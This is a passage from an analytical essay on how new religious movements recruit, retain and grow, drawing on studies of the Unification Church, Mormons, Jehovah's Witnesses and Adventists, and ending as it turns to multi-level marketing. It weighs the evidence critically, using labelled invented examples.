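Barker (2018) argues in *The Unification Church* that people overestimated the movement's size partly because they were more likely to count converts than leavers. Exaggeration suited both sides, because the movement wanted to look successful and its opponents wanted it to look dangerous.

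People who visit a group can make the opposite mistake and conclude that hardly anyone leaves. Suppose 100 people join every year, of whom 60 leave after one year and 40 stay for ten. Once the group's size has settled, it has 60 short-term members and 400 long-term ones. A visitor will find that 87% of members are long-term, even though most people who join leave after one year. Surveys of current members have the same bias.

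Surveys of former members can miss short stays for a different reason. Langone found his respondents through contacts of contacts, and someone who left after six weeks is less likely to know other former members or to think of herself as one. This may be partly why his respondents had stayed so much longer than most of Barker's converts. Barker followed everyone in her starting group, so her figures are the better guide to how long a typical convert stayed in this church, though we can learn little from them about Langone's other 100 groups.

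An article in The Independent gave a higher departure rate, saying research had shown that more than 90% of people who join the Unification Church leave within two years. At that rate, fewer than 10 of every 1,000 workshop guests would have remained, compared with Barker's figure of 40. The writer may have confused the 90% of guests who never joined with the majority of joiners who left.

High departure rates also affect how we should judge deprogramming. If 60% of converts leave within two years anyway, a deprogrammer may have achieved nothing even if most of the members he worked with have left two years later. To show that he made a difference, he would need a departure rate above 60% among similar members. Barker thought deprogramming could even backfire, since many who went through it returned to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

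According to Barker, a large majority of the first cohort of children born into the Unification Church had left by 2011. The church had a chance to shape their beliefs from birth, so their leaving is stronger evidence against irreversible control than the departure of people who had joined as adults a few months earlier. It doesn't show that leaving was easy, or that the church had no hold over those who stayed.

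### The work behind each convert

Conversion rates don't measure how much work recruiters do. Two much larger religions publish figures that give a rough idea of that work, although many of their members live ordinary lives and neither religion resembles the Unification Church of the 1970s.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026), the Mormon church, reported 385,490 convert baptisms in 2025 and 78,596 full-time teaching missionaries at the end of that year, or about 4.9 converts per missionary. If a missionary worked an ordinary 2,000-hour year, each convert would take about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work.

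The real cost is higher, because the calculation leaves out the time ordinary members put in. It also doesn't measure how many converts stay. The church's membership grew by 377,431 in 2025, according to Deseret News' *Latter-day Saint membership passed 17.88 million in 2025 as church's growth accelerates* (2026). Converts and newly registered children came to 477,325, so the church removed only about 100,000 people from its records. In a church of nearly 18 million, deaths alone would account for most of that. Most people who drift away must therefore stay in its records, so the membership total can't be used to work out a retention rate.

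Based on the changes Deseret News reports, the number of missionaries rose by 6% in 2025 while the number of converts rose by 25%, so conversions depend on more than the number of missionaries. Either missionaries became more productive, or something else changed, such as where they worked or how much members helped them. A shortage of missionaries cannot have been the only limit on growth in 2024.

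The last year for which Jehovah's Witnesses published their total preaching hours ran from September 2022 to August 2023. Their *2023 Grand Totals* lists 1.79 billion hours and 269,517 baptisms, or about 6,650 hours per baptism. The average Witness preached for about 17 hours a month, and at that rate would need 32 years to produce one baptism. In November 2023, Fortune (2023) reported on a change to the practice of recording hours, and the *2024 Grand Totals* gives 296,267 baptisms but no total for hours.

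The Witnesses' figure is about 16 times the Mormon one. This does not mean Mormon missionaries are 16 times as effective, because the Witnesses counted preaching by all their members, most of whom preach part-time, while the Mormon figure covers only full-time missionaries. Some of the Witnesses' baptisms are also of members' own children, so converting an outsider takes even more hours than their figure.

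The number of hours Jehovah's Witnesses spend preaching per baptism can change quickly. It rose from about 6,900 in the last full year before the pandemic, based on their *2019 Grand Totals*, to about 10,300, based on their *2022 Grand Totals*. In the later period, they had suspended door-to-door preaching because of Covid and were relying heavily on letters and telephone calls. When they returned to people's doors the following year, their hours rose by 19% and their baptisms by 85%. This suggests that an hour spent in person wins more people than an hour spent writing letters, though the pandemic may have delayed some of the new baptisms.

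The Witnesses also count Bible studies, which are regular lessons with people who have shown some interest. These are a better measure of sustained attention than total hours, which include much knocking on doors where nobody answers. In the 2023 report, Witnesses held an average of 7.3 million studies a month, and there was one baptism that year for every 27 studies in progress. If each study had one student and lasted a full year, about 4% of students would have been baptised. If studies typically lasted six months, twice as many people would have taken part and the rate would be about 2%.

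Most people who accept regular personal lessons still do not join, which counts somewhat against the bottleneck argument. But an hour's lesson a week is far less attention than Ruth got from her three friends, and the Witnesses' figures do not show whether people who received more attention were more likely to join.

### The figures compared

The rates below have different starting groups and end points, so they do not form a ranking.

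| Source | Starting group | End point | Rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barker | Over 1,000 people who agreed to attend a London-area workshop in 1979 | Joined, for more than a week in Sexton's account | About 10% (8% in some accounts) | Leaves out everyone who refused an invitation |
| Sexton, on Barker's study | The same guests | Full-time member two years later | About 4% | Covers one church in one area |
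| Calculated from the two rows above | Those who joined | Full-time member two years later | 40% to just under 50% | Counts people who stayed only slightly more than a week as joiners |
| *Psychological induction into the large-group* | 104 guests at American workshops | Joined the church | 9% | Only about nine people joined |
| Langone's comparison with Billy Graham | People at a rally | Came forward that day | About 1% | Many were already Christians, and coming forward required little |
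| The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | Full-time teaching missionaries, 2025 | Convert baptism | 4.9 per missionary | Omits members' help and later departures |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | Hours of preaching, 2022–23 | Baptism | One per 6,650 hours | Includes members' own children |

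## What keeps members in

A little over half of the people who joined the Unification Church after the workshops Barker studied had left within two years. The others stayed, although they had given up their careers and most of their free time. A group can keep members without locking them in or lying to them by asking for a little more each time, becoming their only company, and taking away what they would need to leave.

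### Small requests that grow

The group kept asking Ruth for more, from the first coffee to the week-long workshop and the shared house. She compared each request with the one before it, and the difference was always small. She also had to explain each decision to herself and her sister, and her reasons usually justified the next request too. If the teaching was worth missing a week of lectures for, she reasoned, it was worth living with the people who taught it. Refusing would have meant admitting that she had been wrong to say yes before.

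People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later, which psychologists call the *foot-in-the-door* effect. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens, and 17% agreed. When a different researcher had asked householders two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed to the large one.

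Later experiments mostly found much smaller effects. Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled their results in a 1983 meta-analysis, and nearly half showed no effect or the opposite one. A year later, James Dillard and colleagues concluded that the effect was small even under the best conditions. The average correlations in such reviews are roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.15 is about the difference between 43% and 57% of people agreeing to the large request.

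Most of these experiments tested one small request followed by one large one, usually from strangers. Ruth faced a long series of requests from friends, so the effect on her may have been greater, but we can't tell from the experiments how much greater. Each new request also gives people another chance to leave. If 90% of those still present agree to each of ten requests and the rest leave, about 35 of every 100 members will remain (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A visitor would meet only those 35 and might think the method works on everyone.

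### Isolation

Ruth's sister lived some distance away, and the group filled Ruth's weekends. After Ruth cancelled two visits, the sisters spoke less often and then stopped. When Ruth began to doubt the group's teaching about families, she could ask only her housemates, who all gave her the same answer. They had all learned it from the same leader, so their agreement was weak evidence, but to Ruth it seemed more likely that she, a newcomer, was wrong than that all her friends were.

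Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s suggest how much a single dissenter can matter. Asch asked students to match lines by length after several actors, posing as fellow students, had all given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the students went along with the others only about a quarter as often. A sister who tells a member that something sounds odd to her plays much the same role as that actor. The size of the effect may not carry over, though, because the students could see the lines for themselves and had only just met the actors, while the member is judging a religious doctrine and lives among friends who believe it.

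Isolation also removes practical help. The house leader controlled Ruth's room, her work and her standing with her friends, so she risked all three by quarrelling with him. She managed to leave because she could sleep on her sister's sofa. However, isolation can result from commitment as well as cause it, since people absorbed in a group often lose interest in everyone else.

### Sacrifice

When she moved in, Ruth gave the group her savings of £3,000. An economist would call this a *sunk cost*, because she won't get the money back whether she stays or goes. It would be a mistake to stay because of it, though she may do so to avoid feeling that she wasted the money. But having no savings is also a real obstacle to leaving, because she can't pay a deposit on a room. After a year without a job, she also has no recent employer to vouch for her. Someone who had sold a house and raised children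 in the group would find it far harder to start again.

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter made sacrifice central to *Commitment and Community* (1972), her study of 30 American communes founded between 1780 and 1860. She counted a commune as successful if it lasted at least 25 years, which nine did. These nine were more likely than the others to make members hand over their property for good, give up ordinary pleasures and break exclusive attachments. The Shakers required celibacy, while the Oneida community in New York treated all its men and women as married to one another. Kanter thought both rules stopped couples from putting each other before the group.

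Nine successes are too few to show which practices mattered. Some communes may also have developed strict rules because they lasted, rather than lasting because of the rules. For example, Robert Owen's settlement at New Harmony in Indiana broke up after about two years, so it had little time to develop customs.

### How a pointless rule can help a group

Some groups impose rules with no obvious use, such as strange clothes or bans on ordinary food. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) argued that rational members could benefit from these rules. He treats religion as a *club good*, which members produce together and enjoy more when others take part wholeheartedly. Anyone can enjoy a lively congregation while contributing little to it, and groups can't simply expel these free-riders because enthusiasm is hard to measure.

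Suppose a group has five devoted members, who each give it four of their five free evenings a week, and five half-hearted members, who each give it one. Each member gets 10 points of benefit a week for every evening that the average member gives. The average is 2.5 evenings, so each member gets 25 points. The group then tells everyone to shave their heads. Members don't mind this among themselves, but outsiders stare, which takes 10 points off the value of each evening spent elsewhere.

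The half-hearted members spend four evenings a week elsewhere, so they lose 40 points under the rule. They leave because that is more than the group is worth to them. The devoted members do better than before.

| For each devoted member | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average evenings given by all members | 2.5 | 4 |
| Value of the group | 25 | 40 |
| Cost of the rule | 0 | 10 |
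| Net benefit | 25 | 30 |

A half-hearted member could instead stay and spend more evenings with the group, which would also raise the average. But a rule can be too embarrassing. If this one were twice as embarrassing, each devoted member would lose 20 points and be left with 20, which is less than they had with no rule.

Experimenters have tested this logic with games played for money, removing ideology, intense interaction and every other special feature of cults (Oxford University Press, 2013). Players could join groups that reduced the return on their private investments. Free-riders tended to avoid these groups, and the players who joined put more into the common pot. The experiment shows that a useless cost can improve cooperation, but not that real groups have strict rules for this reason. In *Religious Identity*, Carvalho lists other purposes such rules could serve, including strengthening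 religious commitment and resisting the surrounding culture.

### Strict communes and lasting communes

According to a related theory, members make sacrifices to show one another that they can be trusted. *Why aren’t we all hutterites?* discusses the anthropologist William Irons's version, in which religious behaviour is a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment. Someone who fasts and prays for hours every day is unlikely to be planning to eat the commune's food all winter and leave before the spring planting.

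In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Sosis and Bressler tested this theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, which needed their members to share the work to survive. Religious communes that imposed more constraints on their members lasted longer, but secular communes with more constraints did not. Sosis also found that secular communes were up to four times as likely as religious ones to break up in any given year.

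Iannaccone's argument does not explain this difference, because a shaved head should put off free-riders in a socialist commune just as well as in a religious one. Perhaps members also have to believe that a rule has a purpose. A religious member can accept a ban on coffee as God's will, while a socialist may ask what it is for and resent it when nobody has a good answer. As with Kanter's communes, though, groups that lasted had more time to accumulate rules.

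In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they allowed for other differences. Survival depended on how many people lived in a commune, whether it owned its land and how long it had already existed. They point out that earlier studies had mostly compared religious and secular communes without allowing for such differences. Their result is evidence against a general survival advantage for religious communes, but it is weaker evidence on whether strict rules helped the religious communes of the nineteenth century.

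These studies of commune survival also don't show how long members stayed, because a commune could last for a century while replacing a third of its members every year.

### Whether people come to believe in what they have given up

Sacrifice might also change what people believe. In the 1950s, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that when people's thoughts conflict, they feel a discomfort he called *cognitive dissonance* and try to reduce it. Ruth thinks of herself as sensible, but she has given her savings to a group she has doubts about. She can't get the money back, so the easiest way to feel better is to stop doubting. Many later psychologists thought this happened only when people felt they had acted freely. On that view, if the group had robbed Ruth of £3,000, she would feel no such pressure to stop doubting, because she would have no decision to justify.

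The usual test of cognitive dissonance is the *induced-compliance* experiment, in which people argue for something they oppose. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had students write in favour of banning alcohol on campus. Students who were reminded that they could refuse ended up much more favourable to the ban than those who were simply told to write. The difference was very large, at 2.4 standard deviations, but each group had only ten students.

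In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues recruited 4,898 people for an improved version of the experiment, run in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most participants who argued against their own views wrote in favour of higher tuition fees. Their average support for the policy afterwards, on a nine-point scale, was 2.60 if the experimenter had reminded them that they could refuse and 2.66 if not, compared with 2.14 among students who had written about something else. The reminder therefore made almost no difference. Writing the arguments raised support by about half a point, or a quarter of a standard deviation, but most students remained firmly against the policy.

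Critics replied that the students who simply received instructions still felt fairly free to refuse (4.44 out of 9 on average), so both groups may have felt dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that nine earlier experiments found even higher ratings in such a group and were still presented as support for dissonance theory. They agree that one procedure's failure does not disprove the theory. But they also found that earlier experiments often had about 20 people or fewer in each group, which makes their large effects hard to trust.

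The replication still supports the weaker claim that people move slightly towards a view when they argue for it. They may persuade themselves by thinking of good reasons. Ruth argues for the group whenever she invites another student to coffee, and she does it for much longer than the five minutes that students in the experiment had. The experiment did not test whether the effect builds up over months.

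*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* uses evidence from outside the laboratory and finds that neither conscription nor fraternity hazing produces the loyalty that dissonance theory seems to predict. Conscription is a poor test, because people who had no choice about serving have little to justify. Hazing is a better test, since students choose to join a fraternity and put up with unpleasant treatment to get in, but it did not predict greater solidarity. Hazing could still help a fraternity by driving out students who didn't much want to belong, which is closer to Iannaccone's argument than to Festinger's.

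### The group that waited for the flood

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous study of people who kept believing after a prophecy failed. The three men infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers the day before. No flood or spacecraft came. According to the book, the most committed followers then believed more firmly than ever and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before.

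In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) uses the researchers' newly available notes to dispute nearly all of this. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months through magazines, press releases and talks with local teenagers. The group broke up soon after the prophecy failed. In 1955, Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically.

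The researchers also influenced the events they described. Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual figure called Brother Henry. After the aliens failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. When he returned and said his doubts were gone, she brightened and wrote a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The book presents this message as the believers' own way of coping.

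Kelly has strong evidence against the claim that the failed prophecy led the group to recruit, but weaker evidence that all the members lost their faith. He found no record that Martin's main followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, formally recanted, and he relies largely on their later silence about the flood. The historian Aaron Gulyas, whom The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* interviewed, objects that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs afterwards. Kelly anticipates this objection, arguing that believing in aliens is different from believing in this prophecy. That distinction is fair for testing Festinger's claim, but the broader belief may matter more for keeping members, since someone can give up a prediction and still follow the person who made it.

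### Why so many people leave

About half of new members leave within two years, even though groups put a lot of pressure on people to stay. This may be because the pressure works mainly on people who have already given up their jobs, savings and outside friends. Someone who has been in a group for a month can usually go back to the life they had before.

Martin's followers fit this pattern. The researchers counted 33 people at meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, and considered only eight of them heavily committed. A new follower whom they called Manya went out for a drink with her boyfriend while the others waited for the aliens, and never returned. Charles Laughead, a doctor, had lost his university job for promoting Martin's teachings. After the aliens failed to appear on the night of 20 December, he told Riecken, "I've cut every bridge", and said he could not let himself doubt. Laughead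 was linking his belief to what he had given up, but he was also trying to comfort Riecken, who had just pretended to be losing his faith.

But Laughead may have sacrificed more and stayed longer because he believed more from the start. This possibility could mislead researchers. Suppose that 100 people join a group, 60 of them half-hearted and 40 devoted. Each year, 70% of the remaining half-hearted members leave, but only 5% of the devoted ones do. The group loses 44% of its members in the first year, 26% in the second and 13% in the third. About 42 people remain after two years, which is close to Barker's result. Long-standing members leave at a lower rate, even though nobody has become more attached to the group and no sacrifice has kept anyone in it.

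If Iannaccone is right, high departure rates may even help strict groups keep going. A group whose demands drive out the half-hearted can put heavy pressure on everyone, lose most of its recruits and end up with a core that rarely leaves, so the departures wouldn't show that the pressure failed.

To find out whether sacrifice itself keeps people in, researchers would need to compare members who believe equally strongly but have different amounts to lose. A charity could offer a room and help with finding work to a random half of the members who contacted it. If more of that half left than of the other, what they stood to lose had been keeping some of them in. But having a lot to lose may not be enough by itself. Many children born into the Unification Church had their parents and most of their friends in it, so they probably had more to lose than a convert of a few months, yet a large majority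 of the first cohort left.

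## How fast new religious movements grow and why most stay small

Ruth's group recruited ten members in a year and lost half of them within two years. Whether such a group grows or shrinks depends on four rates, each counted per member per year.

*Next year's membership = this year's membership × (1 + recruits + births − departures − deaths)*

Suppose a group has 100 members, half of them leave every year, and births cancel out deaths. It must recruit 50 people a year to stay the same size. If 1% of the people it approaches join, as in Ruth's group, its members have to approach 5,000 people a year, or 50 each.

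If a group of 100 loses 50 members a year, it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size and 60 to grow by 10%. A group of 20 growing at 10% a year would have about 50 members after 10 years and 900 after 40, and would need about 89 years to reach 100,000. If it kept recruiting at the same rate but lost 40% of its members each year instead of 50%, it would grow by 20% a year and reach 100,000 in about 47 years.

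Someone who founds the slower-growing of these groups at 35 will still have fewer than 1,000 followers at 75. *The Arithmetic of Social Movements* (Stark and Roberts, 1982) uses plausible growth rates to explain why cults often grow quickly at first and then stall. A tiny group can easily have a high percentage growth rate. Six men founded the Mormon church in April 1830, and it had 62 members by September. Rodney Stark, who had studied Kim's group with Lofland, writes in *The Basis of Mormon Success* (1998) that most of the newcomers were the founders' relatives and closest friends. Once a founder has no more relatives and friends to recruit, growth depends on recruiting other people's relatives and friends.

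Every new member can also recruit, so if each member brings in the same number of people a year, the group keeps growing at the same percentage rate. A shortage of recruiters' time therefore does not by itself explain why a group stops growing. Growth stops only if members become less successful at recruiting or less willing to do it, if they leave faster, or if the group depends on a leader who has no time for more followers.

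### How large most groups get

Stark and Bainbridge catalogued American religious groups to find out how large they usually are. They listed 417 sects founded in the United States and, in a separate survey, about 500 cults. Most were small, and few of the sects were growing fast. Stark later acknowledged, with Pitchford and colleagues, that the catalogues recorded only a few crude features of each group.

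A catalogue also misses groups that collapse before anyone notices them. In *The Patterns, Sources, and Implications of Rapid Church Growth within International Seventh-day Adventism* (2019, first presented in 1996), Lawson thinks that hundreds of religious groups probably form around the world every year and that most fail. The typical new group is therefore probably smaller and shorter-lived than the typical group in a catalogue. Some listed "groups", however, are little more than one person and that person's writings, and it is debatable whether these are failed movements or were never movements.

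### Early Christianity at 3.4% a year

Slow growth can produce a very large religion if it lasts for centuries. In the 1990s, Stark estimated that Christianity had grown by about 40% a decade, or 3.4% a year. At that rate, a congregation of 30 has a net gain of one member in a year. Psephizo's blog post *How fast should the church grow?* sets out his figures.

| Year | Christians |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 |
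| 100 | 7,530 |
| 200 | 217,795 |
| 300 | 6.3 million |
| 350 | 33.9 million |

The last figure is a little over half of the Roman Empire's estimated 60 million people. Stark chose a low starting number because he doubted the thousands of early converts described in the Book of Acts. He relied on historians' estimates for the later years. He also compared his curve with the historian Roger Bagnall's estimates for Egypt, which were based on names in surviving papyri, and the two rose broadly together. The Mormons had grown at a similar rate for a century, so Stark saw no need to assume miracles or mass conversions.

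Stark's main conclusion holds even if his figures are quite far off. If there were 10,000 Christians in the year 40 instead of 1,000, the required growth falls only from 40% to 30% a decade. But the calculation can't show that growth was steady, because any starting and finishing numbers give some average rate. Nobody counted Christians at the time, and ancient writers' claims are unreliable. The historian Keith Hopkins, who worked with much the same curve in 1998, treated constant growth as a convenient assumption, and Stark himself calls the curve "a very small achievement" in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*. Emperors also favoured Christianity after Constantine's conversion in 312, which gave people new reasons to join, and many historians date the Christian majority later than 350.

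### The Mormon forecast

In 1984, Stark used the same arithmetic to project Mormon membership from 1980 to 2080. Deseret News' *14 million Mormons and counting* gives his two estimates for 2080, which assumed growth of 30% and 50% a decade. The figures for 2025 below follow from the same assumptions.

| | End of 2025 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Low projection | 15.1 million | 63.9 million |
| High projection | 28.8 million | 267.5 million |
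| Church records | 17.9 million | 58 million, if growth continues at the 2025 rate |

For a while the high projection looked too cautious. In the Deseret News article *LDS Church growing at warp speed, sociologist says*, Stark pointed out that membership in 1997 had already passed his high estimate for 1999. Growth then slowed. Stewart's *The End of Growth?* (2022) reports that it averaged 1.6% a year from 2009 to 2019, when even the low projection required almost 2.7%. Stewart also cites two other researchers who projected in 1996 that the church would have between 36 and 121 million members by 2020, when it actually had 16.7 million.

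The church then baptised a record number of converts in 2025, and its membership rose by 2.2% from the 17.5 million that The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2025) had reported a year earlier. The previous record was 330,877 converts in 1990, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS Church sees a record rise in converts* (2026), but the church was less than half its present size then. It gained about 43 converts per 1,000 members in 1990 and 22 in 2025. The rate at which it registers new children has fallen even further, from more than 20 per 1,000 members a year in the 1970s to fewer than 6 in 2019, according to Stewart, and to about 5 in 2025.

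Converts added 2.2% to the LDS Church's recorded membership in 2025, children added 0.5%, and deaths and recorded departures subtracted 0.6%. But most people who drift away stay on the records. Religion News Service's *How the LDS Church is growing — and shrinking* (2026) compares these records, which cover about 2% of Americans, with a 2025 survey in which only 0.9% of adults called themselves Latter-day Saints. The survey had just 161 Mormon respondents, but with a total sample of 17,000, the sampling error is only about 0.15 percentage points, too small to explain the gap. In the columnist's congregation, baptisms had risen for two years, but relatively few of the new members kept coming.

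The gap is also large abroad. Stewart reports that the church could not locate about 37% of its members in Chile, and that it keeps such people on its records until they would be 110. Across Latin America, its recorded membership grew by 2.8 million between 1999 and 2018, but its number of congregations fell by 109. Membership is therefore still ahead of the low projection only if it includes people who no longer consider themselves members.

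Jehovah's Witnesses and Seventh-day Adventists also began in the United States and seek converts worldwide. Stewart's figures for 2019 allow a comparison, but the three churches count members differently.

| | Members reported | Whom the figure covers | A measure of participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mormons | 16.6 million | Everyone on the records | Weekly attendance estimated at under 5.3 million |
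| Adventists | 21.4 million | Baptised people on the rolls | Weekly attendance of 9.5 million |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 8.5 million | People who preached in an average month | 20.9 million at the annual memorial service |

The Witnesses look like the smallest of the three only because they use the strictest definition of a member. According to Religion Watch's *LDS stagnation*, the number of Witness congregations tripled between 1981 and 2017, while the number of Mormon congregations grew by a factor of 2.3. Stewart argues that secularisation cannot fully explain the Mormon slowdown, since the other two churches faced it as well. But the churches were not equally exposed to it, because in the mid-1990s half of all Mormons lived in the United States, compared with 9% of Adventists, most of whom lived in poorer and more religious countries.

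Official Adventist growth figures can be too high or too low. Lawson, an Adventist, interviewed more than 3,000 people in 54 countries and found that pastors who missed their baptism targets could lose their jobs. In much of Africa, the church had replaced two years of preparation with a three-week campaign. Two campaigns in Kinshasa produced 1,600 baptisms, but when Lawson asked the city's pastors within three years, they agreed that 50 of those converts still attended. He thought new members got more support when ordinary members recruited them and brought them into their own congregations. In Kenya and New Guinea, however, censuses found twice as many people calling themselves Adventists as the church had on its rolls.

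### What keeps groups small

People join mainly through friends, so a group's growth depends on how many friends its recruits have outside it. Suppose each member eventually converts one in ten of these friends. If every recruit has 20, each brings in two people, and each round of recruitment is twice as large as the last. The doubling would not last long, because friends of friends often know one another, but the group could grow a good deal first. If every recruit has only three outside friends, each brings in 0.3 people on average. The first 100 recruits then lead to 30 more, then 9, then about 3, and growth stops at about 143 people.

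Isolated people may still be easier to win over, because nobody objects to their joining. Suppose recruiters approach 100 isolated strangers and 6 join, while only 2 of 100 well-connected strangers do. The 6 isolated recruits lead to fewer than 3 further converts in total, but the 2 well-connected ones bring in 4 more, who then bring in 8. A group that rewards recruiters for each month's converts will therefore favor isolated people, even though well-connected ones would help it grow more.

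A group can create the same problem by cutting members off from outsiders after they join, as Hare Krishna did. If this reduced a group's departures from 50% to 20% a year, but also reduced its recruits from 50 to 15 per 100 members, the group would go from stable in size to shrinking by 5% a year. The Family, once called the Children of God, required converts to give up their possessions and outside relationships, and looked for new converts mainly on the street. It later had members form sexual relationships with possible recruits. Pitchford and colleagues treat this as a way of creating close ties with strangers, which a group whose members have no outside friends would need.

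The leader's death can also set a group back. After a mob killed the Mormon founder Joseph Smith in 1844, several men competed to succeed him. Most members followed Brigham Young, and the main body set out for Utah in 1846, but some followed his rivals or drifted away. Stark's figures show that membership, not counting British converts at home or those who had emigrated, fell from 17,427 in 1846 to 8,724 in 1852. Total membership still rose, because missionaries had converted tens of thousands of people in Britain. Many were poor and hoped to emigrate, and the church chartered ships to take them to America. A group without a second source of recruits might not have survived the same losses.

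Stark also thinks new religions do badly where established churches are strong. Across 25 Canadian metropolitan areas, he found a correlation of 0.60 between Mormon membership and the share of people with no religion. Across American states, the correlation was 0.65. He left out Utah and Idaho, where many Mormons had been born into the church or had moved there. But other western states also have many residents with no religion and many Mormon families from Utah, so migration could explain part of the American result. Stark measured how many Mormons lived in each place, not how fast their numbers were growing.

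Lawson describes Adventist leaders who wanted stronger competition. In the late 1980s, they voted to tell the British government they opposed letting shops open on Sundays, although Adventists worship on Saturdays and had traditionally welcomed the repeal of Sunday laws. Almost all their British converts had already been somewhat religious, and the leaders feared that Sunday shopping would reduce the number of such people. In China, Adventism spread faster after the Communists expelled its missionaries than it had when it was legal.

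A group in severe conflict with society may frighten away recruits or lose its leaders to prison. In the 1880s, many Mormon leaders went into hiding as the American government prosecuted polygamists, and in 1890 the church stopped allowing new plural marriages. Lax rules can also weaken a group, if Iannaccone is right that strict ones keep out people who contribute little.

Births matter more as a group ages. The Amish have attracted almost no converts for centuries, and many of their children leave the faith, but they have enough children to keep growing. Christian Science recruited many women who were past childbearing age, so it soon needed large numbers of converts just to replace members who died.

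### Whether Stark's theory predicts success

Stark combined most of these causes in a theory of religious success, which began in 1987 with eight propositions about new religions. Stark (1996), in *Why religious movements succeed or fail*, extended it to all religious movements and increased the number to ten. He expects a movement to succeed to the extent that:

1. it keeps much of the religious culture that possible converts already have;
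2. its doctrines make no claims that events could disprove;
3. it is strict, but not too strict;
4. its leaders have legitimate and adequate authority;
5. its members work for it as volunteers, and many of them seek converts;
6. it has enough children to replace members who die;
7. its local competitors are weak and the state regulates religion lightly;
8. its members have strong ties to one another but also make friends outside;
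9. it remains strict enough over time;
10. it brings up its children well enough to limit departures and pressure for easier rules.

Several of these conditions are hard to test because they include the result they are supposed to explain. If a movement declines, a researcher can say it was too strict or not strict enough, or that its leaders' authority was inadequate, without having specified the right level beforehand.

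Stark also says he generalised the theory from the Mormon case, so his 1998 finding that the Mormons met all the conditions is weak support for it. In *Why the Jehovah's Witnesses Grow so Rapidly* (1997), Stark and Iannaccone applied the theory to another group they already knew was successful. Failed groups might have met many of the same conditions.

Lawson's study of the Adventists is a better test because it shows where Stark's explanations do not fit another group. Stark thought the Witnesses had done better than the Mormons in Europe because their beliefs were closer to traditional Christianity. Adventist beliefs are closer still, but Adventists had done comparatively poorly there. The Mormons outnumbered the Witnesses in Latin America, and Stark suggested this was because Mormon teaching had more in common with religions from before the Spanish conquest. The Adventists had no such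 advantage and did even better than the Mormons. Lawson nevertheless found eight of the ten propositions directly helpful. The second proposition has some independent support, since the Witnesses grew more slowly for several years after the world did not end in 1975 as they had expected, while Adventist leaders had avoided setting dates.

The theory's predictions apply only while its conditions hold, so the failure of the Mormon forecast does not refute it. Mormon families became smaller and more of their children left, and the sixth and tenth propositions imply that such changes slow growth. In 1998 Stark was still convinced that the church would become a major world religion, partly because he believed Mormons did best in modern, secular countries. Stewart found the opposite for 1997 to 2017, when membership grew more slowly in countries with higher scores on the Human Development Index,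 which combines income, education and health. These scores accounted for 49% of the variation in membership growth.

The propositions about births and outside friendships are the easiest to test, because researchers can measure both before they know whether a group will succeed. They could record both for several hundred groups in their first five years and see which groups had grown 20 years later. Finding the groups early enough would be the hardest part, since many would disappear before anyone thought to study them.

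## Multi-level marketing and recruitment through friends and family

In multi-level marketing, people sell a company's products, often cosmetics or vitamins, and earn from their own sales and from the purchases of the people they recruit. About 7.7% of American adults have tried it, according to the *AARP Study of Multilevel Marketing* (DeLiema, Shadel and colleagues, 2018), a survey funded by the charitable arm of AARP, an organisation for older Americans. These companies recruit through friends, as religious groups do, but few of them take over participants' homes or cut them off from their families. They therefore help to show how much recruiters can achieve through friendship alone.

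### How participants are paid

Dana, another invented example, joins a company that sells vitamins. She can resell them at a profit, and the company also pays her a commission on whatever her recruits and their recruits buy. These people are her *downline*. Hudson, Dickey and colleagues (2024) describe other common features in *Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosure Statements*, a staff report for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law. Many companies charge a joining fee and pay commission only to people who buy or sell a minimum amount each month. They also rank participants with titles such as "gold" and "diamond", and purchases by a participant's downline often count towards the next rank.

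Suppose Dana has to buy $100 of vitamins a month, can resell them for $130, and gets 5% of what her downline buys. She recruits five people, each of them recruits five, and each of those recruits five more. Everyone makes the monthly purchase, but nobody finds a customer outside the scheme.

| | People | Downline of each | Monthly commission | After the $100 purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 155 | $775 | $675 gain |
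| Her recruits | 5 | 30 | $150 | $50 gain |
| Their recruits | 25 | 5 | $25 | $75 loss |
| The newest recruits | 125 | 0 | $0 | $100 loss |

Dana would have to resell about 26 times her monthly purchase to make $775 from outside customers, so recruiting is a better use of her time. Maher (2024) argues in a law review note that the reward for recruiting is nearly always larger than the reward for selling.

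Of the 156 people in the scheme, 150 (96%) are losing money, although they have the vitamins. Another round of recruiting would not change that percentage. If the newest recruits each brought in five people, their own loss would shrink to $75, but the 625 new people would each be losing $100. Participants as a whole can make money only if outsiders buy the product.

### The line between a business and a pyramid scheme

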